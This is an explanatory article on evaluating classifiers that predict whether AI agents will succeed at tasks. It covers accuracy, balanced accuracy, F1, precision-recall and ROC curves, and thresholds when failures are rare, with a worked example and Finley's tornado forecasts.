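# Evaluating classifiers that predict success: log loss, calibration, precision-recall curves and the choice of threshold when failures are rare

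## Success predictors and the counts behind their evaluation

A success predictor is a classifier that estimates the probability that a particular AI model or agent will succeed at a particular task. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading their output. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) uses an earlier name, "assessor", for a separate module that predicts whether a model will answer a given prompt correctly. Such a module is useful because a model's average benchmark score is little help in predicting whether it will succeed at a user's particular task.

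Evaluators can judge a success predictor by its yes-or-no calls, by how well it ranks tasks, by whether its probabilities match what happens, or by the results of acting on it. The choice among these measures can change which of two predictors looks better, especially when one outcome is much more common than the other. This class imbalance is now common for strong models on familiar tasks, where most attempts succeed.

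### What goes in, what comes out, and who uses it

The easiest input to obtain is the text of the task. Pacchiardi and colleagues turn each prompt into a vector of numbers (an embedding) and train a classifier on those vectors and a model's past results. The resulting predictor works for only that model. To cover other models, they also give the classifier each model's results on a small set of reference tasks, so a newly released model has to attempt only those tasks. This general predictor did about as well as one trained on a single model's full results when the test tasks resembled the training tasks. Every version did clearly worse on other kinds of tasks.

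A second source of evidence is the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it processes the prompt. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) fits a logistic regression to activations at the end of the prompt, before the model generates any of its answer. The activations can also come from a different model. *LLM Router* (2026) runs the query through an open-weight model and uses its activations to predict whether another model, possibly a closed one, will answer correctly.

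Other predictors use the agent's partial run. *EarlyEval* (2026) updates its estimates after every step and stops a benchmark run once success or failure looks certain enough, which reduces the compute needed for testing. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines the partial run with the agent's internal activations at each of its first six rounds.

Whatever goes in, the output is a number p between 0 and 1, and somebody then acts on it. The main uses are:

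- **Routing**, which means sending each query to the model that offers the best balance of likely success and price. Lugoloobi and colleagues matched the best single model on MATH, a set of competition problems, at up to 70% lower cost.
- **Human review**, where a person checks or takes over the tasks with low p.
- **Stopping a run** that looks doomed. Ruan and colleagues cut generated tokens by up to 60% in a text-based crafting game, with a target of letting 90% of the eventual successes finish.

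In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) point out that allocating computation depends on knowing which tasks are hard, while stopping a run depends on knowing whether that particular attempt at the task is going wrong. A predictor can therefore be good for one use and useless for the other.

### A current example: coding agents

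Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict which programming tasks an agent will solve. They borrow item response theory from exam design, where each test-taker has an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 0.5, and when ability exceeds difficulty by about 2.2, it is 0.9. Ge and colleagues first fit abilities and difficulties to public records of which agents solved which tasks. They then train a linear model to predict a task's difficulty from the issue text, the state of the code repository, the tests, and the reference solution. The formula converts a new task's predicted difficulty into a probability for each agent. In some experiments they also split an agent's ability into one part for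 the language model and one for its scaffold (the software that supplies tools and instructions), which lets them make predictions for pairings that nobody has tested.

Their best-known test bed is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix so that the tests pass. On tasks held out of training, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.841. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher p than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

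A baseline that used no information about the task, and predicted only each agent's average success rate, scored 0.718 because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. An "oracle" version, fitted on data that included the held-out results, scored 0.945. The predictor closed a little over half of the gap between these two scores.

The predictor also saw reference solutions, which a live tool would lack because they exist only once somebody has solved the task. It scored 0.786 with the problem statement alone and 0.797 with the repository added, which seems a better guide to what a router could expect on new tasks. On two benchmarks absent from training, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.74. Ge and colleagues mostly have benchmark designers in mind, who could estimate the difficulty of draft tasks without paying for agent runs. A rough ranking may be enough for them, but someone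 deciding which tasks to send to a human reviewer also needs to know how many failures a given cut-off would catch and how many false alarms it would raise.

### Why failures become the rare class

The base rate is the share of all cases that are successes. It depends on both the model and the tasks. A benchmark's tasks stay fixed while models improve, so its base rate rises and failures become scarce.

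On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, where every model gets the same 500 tasks and mostly the same minimal set of tools, GPT-5 solved 69.0% and Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0%, so failures fell from 155 to 15. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. Some of the improvement may not reflect greater skill. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that its material has leaked into training data, and that some of its tests are flawed. Whatever the cause of the improvement, 15 failures are very few for training or testing a success predictor.

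Even tasks chosen because models tend to fail them do not stay hard for long. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 elementary prompts and kept only those that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed at least once. The five best models they then tested succeeded on 96% to 98% of single attempts.

The failures that remain may also be harder to predict. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, its success rate on mathematics rose from 0.866 to 0.920, while the AUROC of their linear predictor fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear predictor still reached 0.76 at the highest effort, so much of the signal was probably still present but harder for a linear predictor to use. These results cover one model on one kind of task, which is too little evidence for a general rule.

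Failures are still common on harder work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 its coding agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In the three collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used for their main analyses, between 52% and 83% of runs failed, though the highest figure comes from Llama-3 models, which are now old. A company that applies one predictor to all its agents' work may therefore face a base rate of success of 0.97 on some tasks and 0.25 on others.

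### A worked example of 1,000 tasks

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent attempts 1,000 tasks, succeeds at 900 and fails at 100, so the base rate is 0.9. A success predictor sorts the tasks into five groups and gives every task in a group the same predicted probability of success, p.

| Predicted p | Tasks | Succeed | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 495 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 285 | 15 |
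| 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **900** | **100** |

In every group, p equals the share of tasks that succeed (495 of 500 is 0.99, 30 of 50 is 0.60, and so on), so the predictor is perfectly calibrated, which real predictors rarely are. The example uses perfect calibration so that any problems that appear below cannot come from miscalibration.

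To turn p into a decision, the user picks a threshold. Tasks with p below it get a flag, which means that the user treats them as likely failures, and the user accepts the rest as likely successes. Once the outcomes are in, every task falls into one of four cells, and the number of tasks in each cell is one of the four counts. At a threshold of 0.5 only the bottom group gets a flag:

| | Succeed | Fail | Total |
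|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** (p ≥ 0.5) | 890 | 60 | 950 |
| **Flagged** (p < 0.5) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The two kinds of mistake are the 60 accepted failures and the 10 flagged successes. When the decision is whether to stop a run, *BAGEN* (2026) calls the first kind a "false continue", which wastes computation on a run that will fail, and the second a "false abort", which stops a run that would have succeeded.

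Precision and recall are ratios of these counts, and each can be computed for either success or failure. Precision is the fraction of predictions of a given outcome that were correct, and recall is the fraction of actual cases of that outcome that were predicted.

| Measure | Meaning | At threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success precision | share of accepted tasks that succeed | 890 / 950 = 0.937 |
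| Success recall | accepted share of all successes | 890 / 900 = 0.989 |
| Failure precision | share of flagged tasks that fail | 40 / 50 = 0.80 |
| Failure recall | flagged share of all failures | 40 / 100 = 0.40 |

All four numbers describe the same predictor at the same threshold. The success figures look very good, but 60 of the 100 failures are not flagged: 20 from the group at 0.60, 20 from the group at 0.80, and 20 from the top two groups. These misses come from the threshold, not from errors in the probabilities. A task with p = 0.60 is more likely to succeed than to fail, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts every task in that group, including the 40% that fail.

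Precision and recall also respond differently to a change in the base rate. Each recall looks at one outcome only, so making failures rarer does not by itself move it. Precision mixes the two outcomes. Writing b for the base rate, S for success recall and F for failure recall:

failure precision = F(1 − b) / [F(1 − b) + (1 − S)b]

With b = 0.9 this gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), the 0.80 in the table. Suppose the agent improves until it succeeds at 97% of tasks, as Claude Opus 5 does on SWE-bench Verified, and both recalls stay the same. Of 1,000 tasks, 30 fail, and the predictor flags 12 of those along with about 11 of the 970 successes. Failure precision drops to roughly 0.53, so about half of the flagged tasks are real failures, down from four in five.

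### Which outcome is "positive"?

Published results usually give "precision" and "recall" without naming the class, and the figures describe whichever outcome the software treats as positive. That is usually the one with label 1, which is the default for yes-or-no outcomes in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. People who build success predictors naturally code success as 1, so the reported precision is 0.937 and the recall is 0.989, both for successes, the easy class. A rule that accepted all 1,000 tasks would score 0.90 and 1.00 on the same measures and catch no failures. F1, a single number that combines precision and recall, also depends on which class is positive, but balanced accuracy, the mean of the two classes' recalls, does not.

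Two papers on stopping agents' runs early define "recall" differently. Ruan and colleagues use it for the share of eventually successful runs that their system allows to finish, while *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) uses it for the share of failing runs that the monitor catches. A recall of 0.90 in the first sense means that the monitor stops one in ten runs that would have succeeded, but it doesn't show how many failing runs the monitor stops. In the second sense, it means that the monitor stops nine in ten failing runs, and a separate number, the false-positive rate, measures the share of runs it stops that would have succeeded, out of all such runs. Anyone comparing the two figures needs the four confusion-matrix counts, or at least needs to know which outcome each paper calls positive.

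## Judging yes-or-no calls: accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1

The simplest way to judge a success predictor is to fix the threshold, let the predictor flag and accept tasks, and compare those calls with what happened. The best argument for this method is that the calls directly affect users, by determining which model a router sends a query to or whether a person reviews a task. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, argue that when users will receive a decision, the rule that turns scores into decisions is part of the system. Developers should therefore fix that rule before the test and evaluate it with everything else. AUROC leaves the rule out because it covers every threshold at once. Some other common measures use a threshold chosen from the test outcomes, which nobody can do with live tasks.

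A ranking measure can stay the same even when the yes-or-no calls change. Suppose a bug in the running example squares every probability, so that 0.80 becomes 0.64 and 0.60 becomes 0.36. The order of the tasks stays the same, so the AUROC does not change. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the predictor now flags 100 tasks instead of 50, which doubles the reviewers' work.

Counts at a threshold are also easy to understand, as in "40 of the 100 failures caught, with 10 false alarms". And some systems output only a label. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, study "judges", which are language models or people that label other models' answers as, say, safe or unsafe. A score computed from labels works for both kinds of judge, while an ROC curve needs a graded score, which a single human annotator doesn't supply. A language model that answers only yes or no when asked whether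 it can do a task doesn't supply one either.

The argument is weaker when developers don't know the threshold in advance, for example because several teams with different review budgets will share one predictor. In that case, Ferrer and colleagues recommend scoring the probabilities instead.

### What researchers report

Accuracy, the share of all calls that are right, is still the usual choice in much of machine learning. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health) conferences. Among the papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL only 33.6% did, and 78.8% reported AUROC. Proper scoring rules, which grade the probabilities themselves, were rare. Fewer than 15%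 of papers used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss.

A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read the papers, and the researchers checked only a handful by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In those checks, the model was reliable on accuracy and AUROC but less reliable on some other measures. The researchers also didn't record how balanced each paper's data were, and accuracy is much less misleading when the two outcomes are about equally common.

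### The accuracy paradox and Finley's tornadoes

At a threshold of 0.5, the predictor in the running example gets 890 + 40 = 930 of its 1,000 calls right, an accuracy of 0.93. A rule that always predicts success scores 0.90. When one outcome is rare, such a rule can even have higher accuracy than a predictor with real skill, which is called the accuracy paradox.

The classic case is from 1884. John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, spent that spring forecasting whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools his results:

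| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast a tornado** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **Forecast no tornado** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley scored his forecasts by the percentage that were correct. For the pooled table, that is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. If he had never forecast a tornado, he would have scored 2,752 / 2,803, or 98.2%. Within a month, someone signing only as "G" wrote to *Science* that an "ignoramus in tornado studies" could average 95% by predicting no tornadoes all season. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G was the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert, who made the same objection under his own name in September.

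Finley's forecasts did contain information. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and fewer than 1% of his all-clears. But 72 of his 100 warnings were wrong, so replacing all of them with "no tornado" would have gained 72 correct calls and lost 28. Accuracy would have risen because it gives a missed tornado and a false alarm equal weight.

Gilbert proposed leaving out the 2,680 easy calls, in which Finley correctly forecast no tornado. Of the 123 cases in which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, he was right in 28, which gives 0.228. A hundred warnings issued at random would have hit about 1.8 tornadoes, so Gilbert allowed for luck by subtracting that number from the numerator and denominator, which gives 0.216.

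The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took a different route in November. He imagined a forecaster who puts some fraction of the questions to an infallible witness and guesses blindly at the rest, and he asked what fraction would produce Finley's table. The answer is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, minus the share of quiet periods for which he gave a false alarm:

28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

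A forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero on this measure. The mathematician Myrick Doolittle soon added another index, on which Finley scored 0.142. Within about half a year, the same four counts had produced scores ranging from 0.142 to 0.966. Murphy reports that the meteorologist Wladimir Köppen later concluded that no single number could properly measure the worth of a forecast.

To avoid Finley's mistake, Ferrer and colleagues advise reporting the predictor's score next to that of the best rule that ignores the inputs. Dividing the predictor's errors by that rule's errors combines the two scores into one ratio, which is above 1 when the predictor makes more errors than the rule. The ratio is 70 / 100 = 0.70 for the running example and 95 / 51 = 1.86 for Finley's forecasts.

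This comparison shows that 0.93 is not a great achievement, but accuracy can still miss useful differences between predicted probabilities. If the probabilities are calibrated, flagging a task raises expected accuracy only when p is below 0.5. The predictor's entire lead over the constant rule therefore comes from the 50 tasks at p = 0.20, where it makes 40 correct flags and 10 wrong ones. Without that group, it would tie with the constant rule, even though it could still separate tasks that fail 1% of the time from those that fail 40% of the time.

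The predictor's lead in accuracy over the constant rule also shrinks as the agent improves. If the base rate rises to 0.97 and both recalls stay the same, the predictor scores 0.971 and the constant rule 0.970.

### Balanced accuracy and the base rate

Balanced accuracy is the mean of success recall and failure recall. A rule that always predicts the same outcome scores 0.5, however rare failures are. The table compares balanced accuracy with accuracy as the threshold rises in the running example.

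| Threshold | Tasks flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Failure recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.93 | 0.694 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 0.92 | 0.778 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.833 | 0.80 |
| 0.97 | 500 | 0.59 | 0.750 | 0.95 |

Accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.5, where the predictor misses 60 of the 100 failures. At 0.9 it catches 80 of them, but its accuracy is lower than if it accepted everything. Balanced accuracy is highest at 0.9, which is also the base rate of success.

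This isn't a coincidence. Take N tasks with base rate b, so that Nb succeed and N(1 − b) fail, and consider flagging one more task whose probability of success is p. With probability 1 − p the task is a failure, and failure recall rises by 1/[N(1 − b)]. With probability p it is a success, and success recall falls by 1/(Nb). On average the flag raises balanced accuracy when

(1 − p)/(1 − b) > p/b

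Multiplying out gives b − pb > p − pb, which simplifies to p < b. The best policy is therefore to flag every task whose chance of success is below average and accept the rest.

In the example, flagging the tasks at p = 0.80 adds 0.20 to failure recall and takes 0.089 from success recall, a net gain. Also flagging those at 0.95 would add 0.15 and take away 0.317, a net loss. The proof requires calibrated probabilities. If tasks given a probability of 0.85 actually succeed 95% of the time, the user would flag the wrong tasks.

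Balanced accuracy also depends on an assumption about how bad the two mistakes are. With 100 failures and 900 successes, missing one failure lowers failure recall by 1/100, while flagging one success lowers success recall by 1/900, so one missed failure counts as much as nine false alarms. In general the ratio is b/(1 − b), where b is the share of successes. This agrees with *A study on cost behaviors of binary classification measures in class-imbalanced problems* (2014), which shows that the weight on the rarer class grows without limit as that class shrinks.

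A nine-to-one ratio may suit some users, but it comes from the mix of outcomes rather than anyone's choice, and it changes when the mix does. At a base rate of 0.97, balanced accuracy counts a missed failure as much as 32 false alarms, although a review takes as long as before and an undetected failure does the same damage. On work where the agent succeeds a quarter of the time, a false alarm counts three times as much as a miss. For Finley's forecasts, one missed tornado would have counted as much as 54 false alarms. That may be closer to most people's view of tornadoes than accuracy's one-to-one ratio, but the match is a coincidence, since the 54 reflects only how rare tornadoes were in his data.

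Collot and colleagues have a good reason to prefer balanced accuracy all the same, because their judges have a different job. They want to compare models by how often each shows some behaviour, such as breaking a safety rule, and they need the judge to preserve the differences between models. They work with Youden's index, J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests:

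J = success recall + failure recall − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

Beh points out that J is the same quantity as Peirce's index of 1884. J and balanced accuracy always rank predictors in the same order.

To see why J suits comparisons between models, suppose that an evaluator uses the share of accepted tasks to estimate how often an agent succeeds. If the true success rate is x, the accepted share is

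(success recall × x) + (1 − failure recall) × (1 − x)

When x changes, the accepted share changes by J times as much, as long as both recalls stay fixed. In the running example, J is 0.389 at a threshold of 0.5, so a true gap of ten percentage points between two agents would appear as 3.9 points. At a threshold of 0.9, it would appear as 6.7 points.

Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 scenarios. In 75.2% of them, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that best ranked the models, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. They drew each judge's two error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, which makes about half of the judges worse than chance, so the margins may differ for judges that anyone would consider using.

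A real case from Collot and colleagues shows how the purpose matters. Two judges labelled 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 violations with 133 false alarms, and judge B caught 47 with 69. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, and Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice. That is right for comparing models, but a team that must check every alarm would get 64 extra false alarms with A's 16 extra catches, so its choice depends on whether one catch is worth four false alarms. Balanced accuracy gives a catch the same weight as about 11 false alarms here, while accuracy gives it the same weight as one.

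Accuracy and balanced accuracy are both special cases of expected cost, a score in which the evaluator states how bad each kind of mistake is, so the base rate doesn't determine their relative weight. Ferrer and colleagues recommend expected cost for all classification decisions.

Balanced accuracy is also noisy when failures are few. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, so catching one more of those failures would raise balanced accuracy by 0.033, as much as avoiding about 32 false alarms would. A single task could therefore account for a difference of a few hundredths between two predictors.

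### F1 and the choice of positive class

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. The fourth count, the true negatives, doesn't appear, which is why swapping the labels changes the result. The running example has a success F1 and a failure F1 at every threshold:

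| Threshold | Success F1 | Failure F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.947 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.962 | 0.533 |
| 0.7 | 0.956 | 0.600 |
| 0.9 | 0.918 | 0.533 |
| 0.97 | 0.707 | 0.317 |

A rule that accepts everything has a success F1 of 0.947 and a failure F1 of zero. Its success F1 is higher than that of the predictor with a threshold of 0.9, which catches 80 of the 100 failures. An F1 reported without a class name is probably success F1, which is less informative than failure F1.

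Gilbert had already run into this problem. His first index, TP / (TP + FP + FN), ranks forecasts in the same order as F1. From Finley's table, he calculated a value of 0.228 for tornadoes and 0.966 for their absence. He concluded that the index fell well short of a fair measure because it depends on how common the event is.

Leaving out the true negatives can still make sense. Murphy describes how two researchers reinvented Gilbert's index in 1949 because dry days on which nobody had forecast rain dominated their evaluations. A team hunting for rare failures may likewise care little about the hundreds of easy tasks the predictor rightly accepts. Failure F1 excludes those tasks, so it reflects the missed failures and false alarms more clearly.

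Unlike balanced accuracy, failure F1 also changes with the base rate. If the base rate rises to 0.97 with both recalls unchanged, balanced accuracy stays at 0.694, while failure F1 falls from 0.533 to 0.455 because about half of the flags are now false alarms. Collot and colleagues count this sensitivity as a defect. It is one when choosing a judge, because the mix of examples in a test set shouldn't determine which judge is chosen. But a reviewer who has to work through the flags would want to know that more of them are false alarms.

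Macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, doesn't depend on which class is labelled positive, but it still depends on the base rate. Neither version lets the evaluator specify how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm. Failure F1 weights them equally in its denominator, and the threshold that maximises it (0.7 among those in the table) may not suit the actual harm each mistake does. For this reason Ferrer and colleagues advise against F1 and its weighted variants. If a paper reports F1 anyway, a reader can use the four counts to calculate the score for the other class and to weight the two mistakes differently.

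## Judging the ranking: how to read a precision-recall curve

Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 all need a threshold. Before choosing one, a developer can still check how well the classifier ranks the tasks by seeing whether those that failed tend to have lower p than those that succeeded.

For some users, only the order of the predictions matters. Suppose a team has time to review 100 of the 1,000 tasks in the running example. It picks the 100 with the lowest p, whatever the exact values, and finds 60 failures. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, part of a textbook on search engines, calls the share of the top k results that are relevant "precision at k". Here the relevant results are the failures, so the team's precision at 100 is 0.60.

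Judging only the order also lets researchers evaluate scores that are unreliable as probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested whether a classifier's confidence could be used to detect its mistakes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, its average confidence in wrong answers was 86%, which on its own would suggest that those answers were right. But a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time, so confidence was a good guide to which answers to check first.

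The team can't estimate how many of next week's tasks will fail from a ranking alone. For that, it needs probabilities that match actual failure rates.

### Both curves, point by point

A precision-recall curve starts from a sorted list. The evaluator moves the threshold through the list, calculates precision and recall at each stop, and plots one against the other. Tasks with the same p have to move together, so the running example has only a few stops:

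| Accepted | Flagged | Success recall | Success precision | Failure recall | Failure precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | – | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.550 | 0.990 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 800 | 200 | 0.867 | 0.975 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 950 | 50 | 0.989 | 0.937 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0 | – |

Reading down the success columns gives the curve with success as the positive class, which stays near the top of the plot and ends at a precision of 0.90. Reading up the failure columns gives the curve with failure as the positive class, which starts at a precision of 0.80 and falls to 0.10.

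Each row describes one split of the tasks into accepted and flagged, so both plots come from the same predictor, even though they look different. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that on a fixed set of cases every point with recall above zero determines all four counts. Anyone who knows how many tasks succeeded and failed can therefore work out one curve from the other.

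Precision on the curve is cumulative, so each point covers every task flagged so far. Going from 100 flags to 200 raises failure recall from 0.60 to 0.80 and lowers failure precision from 0.60 to 0.40. Only 20 of the extra 100 flagged tasks failed, a precision of 0.20. The overall precision is still 0.40 because 60 of the first 100 failed.

A review budget is a straight line through the origin on the failure plot. If the team flags N tasks and 100 tasks fail in total, precision equals recall × 100/N, because both equal the number of failures caught divided by N. Every point that requires N reviews therefore lies on the line with slope 100/N. For 200 reviews the slope is 0.5, and the line meets the curve at a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.40. A team can draw the line for its own budget and read off the share of failures each predictor would catch where that predictor's curve crosses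 the line.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve uses the same splits but replaces precision with the false positive rate, the share of negatives that the predictor labels positive. With success as the positive class, the curve plots success recall against the share of failures accepted. The points are (0.05, 0.55), (0.20, 0.867), (0.40, 0.956), (0.60, 0.989) and (1, 1), and a predictor whose scores are unrelated to the outcome follows the diagonal.

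The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a random success has a higher p than a random failure. Ties count as half, as in the formula in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026). The running example has 900 × 100 = 90,000 pairs of one success and one failure. Each of the 40 failures at p = 0.20 ranks below 890 successes and ties with 10, so it contributes 895 to the total. All 100 failures contribute 80,500, so the AUROC is 80,500 / 90,000 = 0.894.

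Making failure the positive class and reversing the scores gives the same 0.894 because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, every comparison between a success and a failure comes out as before. A precision-recall curve, however, depends on which class is positive.

### Average precision and the gaps between points

Most real precision-recall curves have a sawtooth shape, which the running example doesn't show because of its ties. Suppose a predictor ranks five tasks from most to least likely to fail, and they turn out to be a failure, a success, two more failures and another success. Precision after each task is 1, 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.60. Each success lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged, so the line drops straight down. Each further failure raises both, so the line moves up and to the right.

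The left end of the curve is the least reliable part because precision there depends on only a few flagged tasks. After the first flag, precision can only be 0 or 1. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) notes that precision has no fixed value to approach as recall nears zero, whereas every ROC curve starts at the same corner.

Some plots smooth out the curve's sawtooth shape, usually by replacing the precision at each recall with the highest precision at that recall or any greater one. Stanford NLP justifies this by arguing that almost anyone would look at a few more documents if doing so raised the share that were relevant. In the five-task list, smoothing raises the precision at two failures caught from 0.67 to 0.75. Because smoothing can only raise a curve, a smoothed curve should not be compared with a raw one.

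Average precision turns the curve into one number. When no scores tie, it is the mean of the precision values at each positive case, here (1 + 0.67 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.81. The general formula, which scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* uses, weights each precision P by the increase in recall R since the previous stop:

average precision = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

For failures in the running example this gives

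0.40 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.19 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.554

The same calculation for successes gives 0.979.

To get the failure figure from software, the user has to reverse both the labels and the scores, for example by coding failure as 1 and supplying 1 − p. Reversing only the labels ranks the tasks backwards, which would give the running example an average precision of 0.066. An average precision well below the base rate of the positive class often indicates this mistake.

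Average precision treats the curve as a series of steps. Joining the points with straight lines gives the wrong precision between them. A team that wants to flag between 200 and 500 tasks has to take some of the 300 tasks tied at p = 0.95, and it may as well pick them at random. If it takes half of them, it flags 350 tasks and catches 87.5 failures on average, for a precision of 0.25. The straight line between the two neighbouring points gives 0.295 at the same recall.

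Precision does not follow a straight line between points on the curve, because false positives appear in its denominator and accumulate faster than true positives. Davis and Goadrich therefore interpolate the counts of true and false positives and calculate precision from them. In their most extreme example, a dataset with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, a curve built from a single good point had an area of 0.031 with this method and 0.50 with straight lines. Straight lines are correct on a ROC curve because both axes are rates with fixed denominators.

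The method of calculating the area matters even for the mild curve in the running example. The same stops give an area under the failure curve of 0.554 as average precision, 0.597 with Davis and Goadrich's interpolation, and 0.652 with straight lines that start from a precision of 1 at zero recall. If different software computes the areas for an old and a new predictor, the new one could appear better by almost 0.10 only because of the method.

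Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, ran ten popular tools on one classifier of blood cells and got six different areas under the precision-recall curve, from 0.416 to 0.684. The classifier gave each cell one of only two scores, so the area depended almost entirely on how the tool filled the gaps between points on the curve. In a competition to predict a complication of pregnancy, one team came first of 13 under three of the calculations and last under seven. Most of the tools agreed on AUROC. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to avoid straight-line interpolation and to name the tool, its version and its method.

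Success predictors can have this problem when their scores take few values. A language model that rates its own chance of success in steps of ten percentage points can produce only 11 scores, and many tasks will tie.

### What guessing would score, and the worst possible ranking

The same ranking has an average precision of 0.979 for successes and 0.554 for failures, and each score needs to be compared with random guessing. If a team flags tasks at random, about 10% of the flagged tasks will fail, however many it flags, so the chance line is flat at 0.10 for failures and at 0.90 for successes. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show that the area under the curve for a random classifier equals the height of this line. The predictor's average precision is therefore 0.079 above chance for successes and 0.454 above chance for failures.

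In small test sets, the expected average precision of a random ranking is slightly higher than the base rate of failure, because a failure that lands near the top of the list by chance raises average precision more than one that lands near the bottom lowers it. For 100 failures among 1,000 tasks, it is 0.106 against a base rate of 0.100, a difference that hardly matters. For 15 failures among 500, as with Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified, it is 0.041 against a base rate of 0.030.

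A predictor can also score lower than guessing. Suppose it ranks all 100 failures above all 900 successes. To accept half of the successes, the user must first accept all 100 failures, so even this worst possible ranking has a success precision of 450 / 550 = 0.82 at a recall of 0.5.

Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, worked out this floor for any mix of outcomes. Let π be the share of cases in the positive class and r the recall. True positives then make up πr of all cases. False positives can't make up more than 1 − π, because there are no other negatives to get wrong. So

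precision ≥ πr / (πr + 1 − π)

No predictor can reach the region below this line, and every predictor gets its area for free. Integrating the right-hand side from r = 0 to r = 1 gives the smallest possible area:

minimum area = 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π

With π = 0.9, the minimum area is 1 + 0.1 × ln(0.1) / 0.9 = 0.744. If failures are the positive class instead, π = 0.1 and the minimum is 0.052. If the agent's success rate rises to 0.97, the minimum for successes becomes 0.892, so even a predictor that ranks every failure above every success gets an area that looks respectable.

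Most of the free area lies at high recall, the part that matters to a team that wants to accept nearly all the good work. Between a success recall of 0.8 and 1, the worst ranking in the running example has a mean precision of 0.89. Boyd and colleagues recommend drawing the minimum curve on every precision-recall plot. Few readers need it on a plot for rare failures, where it lies close to the bottom axis, but on a plot for successes it shows how much of the height even the worst ranking reaches.

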